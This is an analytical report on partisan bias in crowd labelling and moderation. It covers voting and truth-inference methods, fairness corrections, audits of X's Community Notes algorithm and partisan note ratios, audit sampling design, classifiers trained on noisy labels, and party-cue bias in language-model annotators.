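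Simple voting outperforms most statistical models on many real datasets, according to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019). *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2023) found that three representative algorithms had similar, and unsatisfactory, accuracy and fairness. On one set of online comments, Singer and colleagues found that majority vote beat Bayesian voting even when they estimated the labellers' error rates from the reference labels. They suggest that the labellers were already reliable, and that many had judged too few comments for anyone to estimate their individual error rates well.

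### Correcting for labellers' politics

Gemalmaz and Yin (2021), in *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, replaced general reliability with a model of political bias. It covers questions where one answer is more flattering, such as whether a statement is factual or just an opinion. The probability that a worker calls a statement factual is:

exp(−a × [(1 − p)(s − c)² + p × z])

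Here c is the worker's politics and s is the statement's, both on a scale from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The correct answer, z, is 0 for a fact and 1 for an opinion. A worker with p = 1 responds only to the correct answer, while a worker with p = 0 responds only to politics. When a is larger, all workers are less willing to say "factual". The algorithm estimates all of these values from the workers' answers alone.

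With a = 2 and p = 0.5, a very conservative worker has a 37% chance of calling a very conservative opinion factual, and the same chance of calling a very liberal fact factual. This worker's answers can't distinguish the two cases. A liberal worker's answers can, because the liberal will call the liberal fact factual every time and the conservative opinion factual only 14% of the time. The algorithm therefore needs workers on both sides, and in simulations its advantage was largest when workers' ideologies were spread out or polarised.

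Gemalmaz and Yin tested the algorithm on 12 statements about gun control, labelled by 110 Mechanical Turk workers. It almost always beat seven other methods, including majority vote, and its advantage grew with the number of workers. But with only 12 statements, one more correct label raises accuracy by about 8 percentage points. The workers also showed little of the bias that the algorithm corrects: the correlation between their politics and the direction of their errors was −0.09 across all the statements and not significant, though it was stronger on the hardest ones. Even in simulations based on the algorithm's own assumptions, majority vote could do best when workers seldom gave the answer that flattered their politics and the group was politically balanced. Gemalmaz and Yin did not compare accuracy on liberal and conservative statements, so we don't know whether the algorithm narrows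 the gap between them.

### Politically balanced panels

A simpler way to deal with labellers' politics is to recruit equal numbers from each side for every post and then take a vote or an average. Equal numbers matter more for votes than for averages, because in a majority vote a side with only moderately more labellers can decide the label whenever the two sides disagree.

Suppose that some accurate posts look suspicious to political opponents, so that 65% of labellers on the other side wrongly flag them, compared with 20% of labellers on the post's own side. In a crowd that is 80% Democratic and 20% Republican, 29% will flag such a post if it is liberal and 56% if it is conservative. A large crowd voting by majority will label all of these liberal posts correctly and wrongly flag all of the conservative ones. In a balanced crowd, 42.5% will flag each kind, so the majority will label both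 correctly.

In this example, a balanced crowd is equally accurate on both sides' posts, but balance doesn't guarantee that its labels are right. If 85% of opponents flagged the posts, 52.5% of a balanced crowd would flag them, and the majority label would be wrong for both sides' posts.

Small panels need a rule for ties. If two Democrats and two Republicans split along party lines, the tie rule determines the labels of exactly those posts that the parties dispute. Singer and colleagues count a tie as a yes in their majority vote, which would flag all of these posts. A platform could instead leave them unlabelled, ask an additional person who belongs to neither party, or require support from both sides before applying a label. The last option is related to how X ranks its Community Notes.

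The evidence that balancing improves accuracy is weak. Godel and colleagues' balanced crowds were no more than 63% accurate, and Sanderson and Tucker report that choosing people with high political knowledge instead raised this to only 64%. In the troll experiment, the worker's party had no significant effect on accuracy, so balancing would have helped little unless Democrats and Republicans mislabeled different tweets.

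It is also unclear whether ordinary majority vote underrepresents the views of one party's annotators. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared individuals' labels with the majority's in a large dataset on whether texts were positive or negative. Average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals, and the differences were not significant. The difference by race was significant, with averages of 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. These figures measure how well the final labels reflect each group's opinions. They don't measure whether the labels are less accurate for one party's posts.

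### When shared biases accumulate

Singer and colleagues (2026) studied how voting changes the parity gap, the difference between the two groups' flag rates. Suppose every labeller flags 45% of liberal posts and 55% of conservative ones, and that their votes on any side's posts are independent. Each labeller has a parity gap of 10 points. A majority vote makes it larger:

| Labellers | Parity gap after majority vote | Upper bound |
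|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 19 points | 21 points |
| 11 | 27 points | 31 points |
| 101 | 69 points | 95 points |

The upper bound comes from their formula:

parity gap of the majority ≤ 0.469 × (sum of the labellers' parity gaps) / √V

V is the smaller of two totals, one for each side's posts. Each total is the sum of l(1 − l) over all labellers, where l is a labeller's flag rate on that side's posts. If all labellers lean the same way, the sum of their gaps grows in proportion to the number of labellers, R, but √V grows only with √R. The bound therefore grows with √R, since voting removes the random differences between labellers but not the bias they share.

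The formula adds up the sizes of the labellers' gaps regardless of their direction, so it gives the same bound for a panel whose members all lean one way as for a balanced panel whose biases cancel out.

The example also assumes that, within a side, people's votes are independent. That can't be true of a mix of deserving and undeserving posts if labellers can tell them apart, because one person's yes makes it more likely that the post deserves the label and that others will say yes too. The example is more realistic when all the posts are borderline.

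If enough labellers can tell posts apart, the parity gap instead approaches the true difference between the base rates. Singer and colleagues proved that it does so exponentially fast, and worked out how many good labellers majority vote needs. Let g be the share of labellers who are right with probability at least ½ + ε, and h the share of poor labellers, who are right with probability at least C. The condition is:

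g(1 + 2ε) + 2Ch > 1

This amounts to requiring an average accuracy above one half, even if everyone outside these two groups is always wrong. In the worst case, where the poor labellers are always wrong too, good labellers must make up more than 62.5% of the crowd if they are right 80% of the time, and more than 83% if they are right 60% of the time. Bayesian voting needs a smaller share of good labellers, because it can reverse the answers of labellers known to be usually wrong.

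The condition has to hold for nearly every post, not just on average. A crowd that is right only 25% of the time on a fifth of liberal posts does not meet it, so the accuracy gap in the first table never closes.

Singer and colleagues also ran simulations, in which majority vote amplified bias with fewer than 15 labellers and converged with more. These simulations only weakly support the idea that bias accumulates, because half of the posts in each group deserved the label and labellers were as likely to miss a post that deserved it as to flag one that didn't. With an odd number of labellers, the expected flag rate is therefore 50% in both groups, however skilled the labellers are. Any difference in flag rates must come from chance or from how the voting rule treats ties.

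### Forcing equal flag rates

Researchers have also tried to impose parity on the final labels. Li, Sun and Wang (2020), in *Towards Fair Truth Discovery from Biased Crowdsourced Answers*, warned that biased answers could lead to discrimination against political groups, among others. Their method, FairTD, treats each answer as the sum of the truth, the labeller's bias towards the post's group, and random error. It corrects the answers of labellers who violate parity, weights each labeller by estimated accuracy, and repeats these steps until the groups' flag rates are close enough. They also adapted a simpler method, Post_TD, which flips some of the finished labels until parity holds.

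FairCrowd, the algorithm by Singer and colleagues, also works on the output of any aggregation rule, but it uses the estimated probability that each post deserves the label. Normally a post is flagged if this probability exceeds 50%. FairCrowd raises that threshold for the group with the higher flag rate and lowers it for the other, by the smallest amount that brings the difference in flag rates within a chosen limit. If many posts fall exactly on a threshold, it flags a random share of them. No other rule that meets the limit makes fewer errors if the estimated probabilities are correct. Poor estimates can make the labels inaccurate, even though the flag rates still meet the limit.

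They tested it on predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, on toxic comments and on hate speech. It generally outperformed Post_TD, particularly under strict limits, and did at least as well as FairTD when applied to a simple majority vote. It also ran in under two seconds on datasets where FairTD had not finished after 30 hours. Stricter parity usually lowered F1, their measure of performance, though not for majority votes about defendants. None of the datasets compared liberal with conservative posts.

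For the troll tweets, with base rates of 12% and 51%, the mistakes that parity forces on even a perfectly informed crowd would be expensive:

| Flag rate for both sides | Accuracy on liberal posts | Accuracy on conservative posts | Forced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 61% | 39 conservative posts missed per 100 |
| 31.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 19.5 liberal posts wrongly flagged and 19.5 conservative posts missed per 100 of each |
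| 51% | 61% | 100% | 39 liberal posts wrongly flagged per 100 |

All three rows satisfy parity, but the accuracy gap ranges from +39 to −39 points. The average accuracy across the two sides is at most 80.5%. Allowing the flag rates to differ by 10 points would raise that maximum only to 85.5%.

The three-person crowd from the earlier example would lose slightly less accuracy, because it already makes mistakes. Bayesian voting flagged 7% of liberal-targeting tweets and 51% of conservative-targeting ones. FairCrowd would reverse the voting thresholds, requiring a majority to flag a liberal-targeting tweet and unanimity to flag a conservative-targeting one. Both flag rates would then be about 29%, and accuracy would fall from 89% to 77% on liberal-targeting tweets and from 92% to 78% on conservative-targeting ones. If the site banned political tweets, it would remove about 20 non-political tweets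 out of every 100 from liberal-targeting accounts and leave up about 22 political tweets out of every 100 from conservative-targeting accounts.

These losses in accuracy depend on the reference labels. If the labels also counted tweets about social justice as political, as in Cirone and Hobbs's shares of 54% and 75%, parity would lower a perfectly informed crowd's average accuracy by about 10 points instead of 19.5. A platform that doubts its definition of "political" therefore has more reason to fix the definition first than to equalise the flag rates.

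## Auditing a platform that has no agreed correct labels

Every measure of accuracy so far has compared the crowd with a reference label. Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write and rate, have no such label. But X publishes every note and rating, so outsiders can look for political bias indirectly.

### How a note reaches the public

To join Community Notes, a user needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*). New members can only rate other people's notes, but those who rate reliably may later write their own. A writer picks a post, says whether it is misleading and explains why. Other members then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

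At first only members can see the note, and its status is "needs more ratings". If enough people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, X shows it to everyone under the post. If they agree that it is unhelpful, X hides it behind an extra click even for members. X normally stops rescoring a note after 14 days.

Most notes never get a verdict. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers all the notes published up to March 2025. Of those that called a post misleading, 12% were rated helpful, 3% were rated not helpful and 85% stayed undecided. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the undecided notes include some with too few ratings and some that an automatic gate blocked because their early ratings split sharply along political lines.

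### Separating helpfulness from politics

X converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, and fits a model that predicts the rating η that rater r gives note n:

η = β₀ + βₙ + βᵣ + θₙ × θᵣ

Here β₀ is a baseline for all ratings, βᵣ is the rater's leniency, and θᵣ and θₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a political scale. When the positions have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, βₙ, is the note's helpfulness after the model accounts for politics. X shows the notes with the highest βₙ.

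The model receives no information about anyone's politics. It chooses all of these values to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 5λ(β₀² + βₙ² + βᵣ²) + λ(θₙ² + θᵣ²)

The λ terms penalise large values, five times as heavily for the β terms as for the θ terms. The model therefore tends to attribute a pattern of ratings to politics where possible. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the factor of five is arbitrary and affects how many notes seem to have broad support.

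In the invented example below, 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate each of two notes. The baseline is 0.5, and θᵣ is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters. The calculation leaves out leniency and the penalties.

| | Left raters' average | Right raters' average | Plain average | θₙ | βₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | −0.35 | 0.05 |
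| Widely accepted note | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |

The partisan note has the higher plain average because most of its raters lean left, but its βₙ is much lower. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti refitted the model, 90% of the notes that X had shown scored above 0.18, so X would probably show only the widely accepted note.

In the United States, the scale the model learns closely matches party politics. θₙ was negative for 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress and positive for 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members.

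A note appears only if both sides accept it, so a true note that one side dislikes may never appear. Only 6.0% of American notes that mentioned presidential candidates or parties were rated helpful, compared with 39.0% of notes about scams. In 2026, raters reached no consensus on a rumour about the vote count for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. County records and the Associated Press's explanation of its own data feed contradicted the rumour, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*.

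### Rebuilding the figure of 2.3

Renault and colleagues' ratio of 2.3 compares helpful notes on Republicans' posts with those on Democrats' posts. They took English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called a post misleading, and inferred each poster's party using two methods based on the accounts the poster followed. If these disagreed or one was unavailable, they used a language model to infer the party from the poster's 500 most recent tweets. They kept only posters whom at least two methods put in the same party.

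This left 218,382 notes on 162,228 posts. The table combines the team's percentages with the account counts that Nudo and colleagues give for the same data.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a proposed note | 18,251 | 20,889 | 0.87 |
| Proposed notes | about 131,100 | about 87,200 | 1.50 |
| Share of notes that became helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.31 |

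The figures are consistent, since 1.50 × 1.54 = 2.31. About half of the imbalance therefore arises when writers choose posts and half when raters judge the notes. Renault and colleagues call the last row a count of posts, but its two numbers add up to the paper's total of 19,569 helpful notes. Some posts have several notes, so the ratio for posts may differ slightly.

The ratio also depends on the method used to infer party. It falls to 1.7 with one of the two follower-based methods alone and to 2.1 with the other. The combined method may give a higher ratio because it drops people who are hard to classify, and misclassifying people shrinks the measured difference between the parties.

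A surplus of Republican posts on X doesn't seem to explain the result. In a random sample of 474,394 English tweets containing the word "the", Democrats had written more than Republicans, although the Republican share had grown since Elon Musk bought the company. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only a thousand accounts had written the posts that received 36% of all notes. The more relevant comparison would be each party's share of widely read posts, which a random sample doesn't measure.

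### The outcome test

The figure of 2.3 compares only flag counts. Renault and colleagues' success rates come closer to measuring accuracy because they can be used for an outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for detecting discrimination in lending. If a bank demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, the Black applicants it accepts should default less often. Similarly, if writers flag Republicans on weaker grounds, raters should reject more of the notes on Republicans' posts.

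Raters approved 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats'. Taken at face value, this suggests that writers flagged Democrats on weaker grounds. Only 13 of the 1,011 notes on President Biden's posts were rated helpful, but leaving out his account raises the Democratic rate only from 6.78% to 6.84%. The topic and the poster's follower count, verified status and number of tweets don't explain the difference either. After adjusting for them, Renault and colleagues found that the odds of being rated helpful were 63% higher for notes on Republicans' posts, compared with 60% higher in the raw figures.

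An average success rate can still mislead, because bias affects how weak a note writers are willing to propose. The invented figures below match both success rates and the ratio of proposed notes, even though the writers in this example are biased against Republicans.

| Kind of post | Chance that a note succeeds | Notes on Democrats' posts | Notes on Republicans' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant hoax | 20% | 120 | 700 |
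| Doubtful claim | 5% | 880 | 200 |
| Trivial slip | 1% | 0 | 600 |
| Total notes | | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Successful notes | | 68 (6.8%) | 156 (10.4%) |

These writers flag trivial slips only when a Republican makes them. Notes on Republicans' posts still succeed more often overall, because so many are about hoaxes. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to compare the weakest notes on each side, which succeed 5% of the time on Democrats' posts and 1% of the time on Republicans' posts. But in real data, nobody knows in advance which notes are the weakest.

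A low success rate also doesn't mean that raters rejected the notes, since most notes never get a verdict. If notes on Republicans' posts attract more raters, a larger share of those notes will get a verdict even if they are no better. R Street avoids this problem by measuring the share of fully reviewed notes that succeed. Calculating that share separately for notes on each party's posts would make a better outcome test.

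The test also assumes that the raters are fair. Requiring agreement across political lines gives some protection, because Democratic raters can't get a note shown on their own, but it doesn't protect against errors that both sides share. If raters of both parties recognise falsehoods about health more easily than falsehoods about the economy, notes will succeed more often on posts from whichever party posts more falsehoods about health. Republicans wrote 82% of the health posts with helpful notes and 64% of the economy posts with helpful notes.

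### Who proposes and rates the notes

Critics argue that Republicans are simply caught more often. A column in Science 2.0 claims that Democrats mobilise to demand notes, and that agreement among raters means little unless the raters are diverse. It also objects to the short study period, because Democrats used to make many of the health claims for which Republicans now get notes. The last point is fair, because 18 months of results can't show that one party always posts more misinformation.

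People on both sides target their political opponents. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, Allen, Martel and Rand found that raters in the American pilot were more likely to challenge posts by people they disagreed with politically. Later data show the same pattern among writers, as those who approve of notes on right-leaning accounts also tend to write them. Nudo and colleagues found that raters return to the same targets. Their fitted curve levels off at about 430 different authors per rater, compared with 970 when they shuffled the authors at random.

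If left-leaning members write more notes, that alone could explain why 60% of proposed notes were on Republicans' posts. Renault and colleagues reply that the imbalance should then shrink among notes rated helpful, which need cross-party agreement, but the Republican share instead rises to 70%. This is a good answer to the claim that Democratic writers produced the whole result. It is less convincing as proof that misinformation explains the rest, because the Republican share would also rise if notes on Republicans' posts were about less divisive subjects.

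The critics' claim about demand for notes doesn't fit the evidence on requests. Any X user can request a note on a post. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of 98,685 requested posts, found that users more often request notes on Democrats' posts, while note writers more often choose Republicans' posts. Writers also favoured posts that were more misleading and authors with more exposure to misinformation. Their choices could therefore reflect political bias, better judgement than the requesters', or both.

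We know less about the raters' politics, because X doesn't link them to their accounts. Nudo and colleagues inferred it from how people rated the notes in Renault and colleagues' data. They counted a helpful rating as a vote against the post's author and an unhelpful one as a vote for the author:

L = [(against Democrats − for Democrats) + (for Republicans − against Republicans)] / all ratings

Scores range from −1, for a rater who always sided with Democrats, to +1, for one who always sided with Republicans. The average was −0.08, slightly Democratic, but the most active tenth of raters leaned clearly Republican.

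This measure can make a fair rater look biased. Suppose a rater approves 60% of the notes they see on each party's posts, and 60% of all the notes they see are on Republicans' posts. Out of 100 ratings, they cast 36 votes against Republicans and 24 for them, and 24 against Democrats and 16 for them. Their score is (8 − 12)/100 = −0.04, half of the observed average, even though they favour neither party. If Republicans' posts deserved more notes, a perfectly accurate rater would seem to favour Democrats even more.

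A few very active raters affect what the public sees. When Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 helpful notes (about 3%) lost that status. They did not report which party's posts those notes were on, so we don't know whether these raters help one side.

### Posts that authors delete

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti raise a more serious objection. Researchers can infer an author's politics only if the post still exists when they collect the data, and authors often delete a post after it gets a helpful note. If left-leaning authors do this more often than right-leaning ones, the data will undercount the helpful notes they received.

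For deleted posts, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the sign of the note's θₙ as a stand-in for the author's politics. The last row below applies their deletion rates to the figures for surviving American posts.

| | Left-leaning authors | Right-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted, among posts with a helpful note | 45.2% | 35.9% |
| Deleted, among posts with other notes | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| Helpful notes, among surviving posts with a note | 8.3% | 12.9% |
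| Helpful notes, corrected for deletion | 11.8% | 16.1% |

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give 15.6% for the last figure, but their deletion rates imply 16.1%. Either way, the difference between left and right shrinks but does not disappear. If the same rates held in Renault and colleagues' data, the ratio of helpful notes would fall from 2.3 to about 2.0.

Deletion could explain the whole difference only if the gap between left- and right-leaning authors' deletion rates were much larger than estimated. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's example of how this might happen, left-leaning authors delete 48.5% of posts with helpful notes and right-leaning authors delete 16%, but the researchers' estimate for right-leaning authors is more than twice that. They suggest that politically engaged left-leaning users may delete more than the estimated 45.2%, but they have not measured this directly.

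Across all the notes in their data, including those on deleted posts, notes with a negative θₙ succeeded about as often as notes with a positive one. American notes by left-leaning writers also succeeded about as often as those by right-leaning writers (15.0% and 15.4%). These results are harder to reconcile with a large partisan difference. Writers mostly target the other side, so if notes on right-leaning posts were much stronger, we would expect left-leaning writers to succeed noticeably more often.

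But the sign of θₙ is least reliable for the notes that matter most here, those that both sides find helpful. Their θₙ is close to zero, so a small error can give it the wrong sign and hide a real difference. A right-leaning writer's average also includes any notes they wrote on right-leaning posts, and those notes may do well because they criticise the writer's own side. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that public data are not enough to determine the size of the partisan difference.

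### The same pattern in other countries

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared surviving posts in other countries. For posts with a proposed note, the last column shows the likelihood that a right-leaning post got a helpful note divided by the likelihood for a left-leaning post. These ratios are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

| | Right-leaning share of posts with a request | With a proposed note | With a helpful note | Relative success of right-leaning posts |
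|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 48% | 57% | 65% | 1.4 |
| Spain | 37% | 45% | 53% | 1.4 |
| France | 35% | 53% | 59% | 1.3 |
| Japan | 54% | 54% | 59% | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 41% | 57% | 63% | 1.3 |
| United States | 42% | 58% | 69% | 1.6 |

In all six countries, the right-leaning share is higher among posts with helpful notes than among posts with proposed ones, so American politics alone seems unlikely to explain the difference. The countries aren't independent tests, however, because the same algorithm scores all the notes together and most raters outside the United States also rate American notes. Differences in deletion could also affect every country's result.

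### Falsehoods without a note

The outcome test covers only posts that somebody has noted. In October 2026, the watchdog NewsGuard looked for posts on X that spread false claims about the US midterm elections and found that 93.1% had no public note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no post with a note for 23 of the 27 claims.

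Earlier checks also found many misleading posts without accurate notes. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found no accurate note on 209 of 283 misleading election posts, or 74%, according to Fortune (2024). Around that year's European elections, 11.7% of 894 tweets that fact-checkers had judged false or misleading carried a note or a similar label, according to Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed*. Each group chose its own posts, so the higher figure for 2026 doesn't show that the system got worse.

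With so many misses, the ratio of helpful notes tells us little about how much misinformation each party posts. Leaving aside wrong notes, it is the product of two ratios:

ratio of helpful notes = ratio of misleading posts × ratio of catch rates

The catch rate is the share of misleading posts that get a public note. A ratio of 2.3 could mean that Republicans wrote 2.3 times as many misleading posts as Democrats and X caught the same share from both parties. It could also mean that the two parties wrote the same number of misleading posts and X caught 6.9% of the Republicans' and 3.0% of the Democrats'.

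NewsGuard's published figures have no breakdown by party. Musk's account spread at least four of the false claims without getting a note, but examples like this don't give a catch rate for either side. Even a breakdown by party could detect only a large difference. If the roughly 188 posts were evenly split between the parties, the margin of error on the difference in catch rates would be about seven percentage points, as large as the overall catch rate.

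The evidence also doesn't show how often wrong notes get approved, or on whose posts. Columbia Journalism Review describes one proposed note which wrongly said that a recent MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. X's system worked as intended and never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim.

The programme has also changed since Renault and colleagues collected their data. AI systems now write notes too, and six run by X dominate the AI-written ones, according to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026). In R Street's seven months of data, AI systems wrote 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those shown. If AI systems and human writers choose different posts, the partisan ratio may have changed.

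Meta's version is harder to audit because Meta publishes only helpful notes. Without the unsuccessful ones, nobody outside the company can calculate success rates, so even the basic outcome test is impossible. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 published notes from the month before the midterms and used an AI model to find the 1,669 about US politics. He agreed with the model on 90% of the notes he checked. Counting notes by party would also be a poor measure of misinformation on Meta, because many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of correcting a claim.

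### A random sample, judged blind

To measure accuracy, an auditor needs posts that neither note writers nor watchdogs selected. The audit could start with a random sample of widely read political posts from each side, saved within minutes of publication so that posts deleted later stay in the sample. Renault and colleagues collected their random tweets through X's developer interface, so outsiders can get at least some of the necessary access.

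The auditor would record each author's party separately and remove names, pictures and any notes before passing the posts to the judges. A post's wording will often reveal its politics, so the blinding can't be complete. The judges, equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans with fact-checking experience, would then research each post and decide whether it was misleading under X's own definition. Because fact-checkers' neutrality is disputed, the auditor would report the Democratic and Republican judges' verdicts separately to show how much the result depends on the judges' party.

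After 14 days, when X normally stops rescoring notes, the auditor would check which posts had a public note and compare the two sides' error rates. A simple random sample would have to be very large. If 5% of posts are misleading, the auditor would need about 460 misleading posts per side to distinguish a catch rate of 7% from one of 3%, and the judges would have to research 9,200 posts per side to find them.

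Sampling posts with notes separately from posts without them takes much less work. Suppose one side published 100,000 widely read political posts, of which 400 have a public note. The judges research all 400 and a random sample of 2,000 of the others.

| | Posts | Share judged misleading | Estimated misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a public note | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Without a public note | 99,600 | 5% | 4,980 |

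The catch rate is 360/(360 + 4,980), or 6.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5.7% to 8.2%. A catch rate of 3% on the other side would have an interval of about 2.5% to 3.7%, so 2,400 posts per side would be enough to tell the two rates apart. The same sample also measures wrong notes, which here appeared on 40 of the roughly 94,700 posts that weren't misleading, or about 0.04%.

This design also works on Meta's platforms if researchers can obtain a random sample of posts. The auditor only has to see whether a note appears under each post, and doesn't need the ratings or unsuccessful notes that Meta keeps private.

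## Classifiers trained on crowd labels and language models used as labellers

A classifier trained on crowd labels can repeat the crowd's mistakes on every post a platform receives, whereas a wrong note on X affects one post. The classifier estimates how likely labellers are to flag a post, and typically flags it if the estimate exceeds 50%. If labellers wrongly flag liberal posts more often than conservative ones, the estimates are too high for posts with liberal vocabulary, and the classifier flags those posts on weaker evidence.

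### How a small difference in labels becomes a large one

Suppose a platform wants to flag toxic posts and has crowd labels for 1,000 posts by liberals and 1,000 by conservatives. In each group, 400 posts are calm and none of these are toxic, 200 are abusive and all of these are toxic, and 400 are heated and 160 of these are toxic. The crowd's only mistakes are flagging 25% of the non-toxic heated posts by liberals and 10% of those by conservatives. A classifier trained on these labels can recognise heated language and each group's vocabulary, but it can't tell which heated posts are toxic.

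| | Liberal posts | Conservative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Heated posts that deserve the flag | 160 of 400 | 160 of 400 |
| Heated posts that the crowd wrongly flags | 60 | 24 |
| Share of heated posts with a "toxic" label | 55% | 46% |
| What the classifier does with heated posts | Flags all | Flags none |
| Classifier's true errors | 240 wrong flags | 160 misses |
| Errors according to the crowd's labels | 180 | 184 |
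| True accuracy on all 1,000 posts | 76% | 84% |
| Accuracy according to the crowd's labels | 82.0% | 81.6% |

The crowd was right about 94% of liberal posts and 97.6% of conservative ones, a gap of under four points. The classifier's gap is eight points, but it doesn't show up on a test set labelled by the same crowd. The crowd wrongly flagged 60 liberal posts, so 60 of the classifier's errors are counted as correct. It also wrongly flagged 24 conservative posts, so 24 of the classifier's correct answers are counted as errors.

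With f for the crowd's false positive rate on a kind of post and m for its false negative rate, the classifier flags that kind of post if the share that truly deserves the flag exceeds:

(0.5 − f) / (1 − m − f)

The threshold is 33% for heated liberal posts and 44% for heated conservative ones. The true share, 40%, lies between them.

An auditor who checked error rates against the crowd's labels would notice that the classifier seems to miss 48% of toxic conservative posts and no toxic liberal ones. But if labellers always flag a harmless liberal slogan, the classifier will flag it too, and every one of those flags will count as correct because the crowd also labelled the test set. To find that error, the auditor needs posts with reference labels from someone other than the crowd.

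### Correcting for errors that differ between groups

Label noise is group-dependent when labels are wrong more often for one group than for another. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, showed that standard fairness methods can worsen its effects. In a dataset of census records, they flipped 30% of the women's labels at random and left the men's labels intact. They then trained a classifier to have equal true positive rates for women and men, as measured by the noisy labels. The men's false positive rate rose from 47% to 84%, and accuracy for men fell from 80% to 73%.

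Their first remedy changes the penalty, or loss, that the classifier incurs in training. If loss(yes) is the ordinary penalty when the correct label is yes, and loss(no) the penalty when it is no, the corrected penalties are:

post labelled yes: [(1 − f) × loss(yes) − m × loss(no)] / (1 − m − f)

post labelled no: [(1 − m) × loss(no) − f × loss(yes)] / (1 − m − f)

For the 400 heated liberal posts in the example, f is 0.25 and m is 0. With a penalty of 1 per error, the total penalty is 180 × 1.33 = 240 for flagging all of them and 220 − 180 × 0.33 = 160 for flagging none. These totals match the true numbers of errors. Flagging none has the lower penalty, so the corrected classifier leaves the posts up, as it does with heated conservative posts.

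The correction works here because it uses the error rate for heated posts. Wang and colleagues assume a single pair of error rates for each group, whatever the post says. Across all 640 liberal posts that don't deserve flagging, the crowd's false positive rate is only 9.4%. With that rate, flagging the heated posts appears to cause 199 errors and leaving them up appears to cause 201, so the classifier still flags them.

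A second method, group-weighted peer loss, subtracts the classifier's penalty on a random post paired with another post's label, which removes the reward for simply predicting the most common label. It requires only the sum of the two label error rates for each group. On the census data, with different label noise for women and men, the largest difference between the classifier's error rates for the two groups was 8.4 percentage points without correction, 1.5 with the first method and 1.2 with the second.

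The corrections can also increase the difference. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, the first method increased it from 2.7 points to 11.8. When Wang and colleagues ran both methods on the census data without adding noise, the difference rose from 0.5 points to more than 3.5. A platform therefore needs evidence that its labels are worse for one side before it corrects them.

That evidence is hard to get from the labels alone. Wang and colleagues estimated the noise rates by looking for labels that conflict with a trained classifier's confident predictions. The slogan example would produce no conflict, because the classifier would confidently predict the crowd's wrong label. Their experiments also used artificial noise, and none compared liberal with conservative posts.

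Later methods allow the noise to depend on the individual post. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes a way to correct labels before training, describes several. Tjandra and Wiens learn where the errors fall from a small "alignment set" whose correct labels are known, so their method could in principle find the slogan. Fair-OBNC corrects labels in a way that favours demographic parity, which would add errors wherever the two sides' base rates differ.

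### The same text under different party names

A platform could avoid the crowd's errors by having a language model label posts directly from a written rule. The model's labels may still depend on party, because language models learn from human writing, which links parties with particular positions. Researchers can measure this effect by changing only the party named beside a text and comparing the labels.

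Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested whether party cues affect how people label political statements. Ten coders each read 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and decided whether each was positive, negative or neutral. The researchers randomly attributed each statement to one of four parties or to none. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model labelled every statement ten times under each of the five conditions.

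The table shows regression coefficients relative to statements with no party. A positive number means more positive labels.

| Party named | Human coders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00, not significant | 1.03 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09, not significant | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.80 | −2.77 |

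Naming the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and naming the Freedom Party made them 15.9 points less likely to do so. The logistic coefficients probably exaggerate the difference between the models and people, because such coefficients grow when answers vary less at random, and the models answered much more consistently than ten different coders would.

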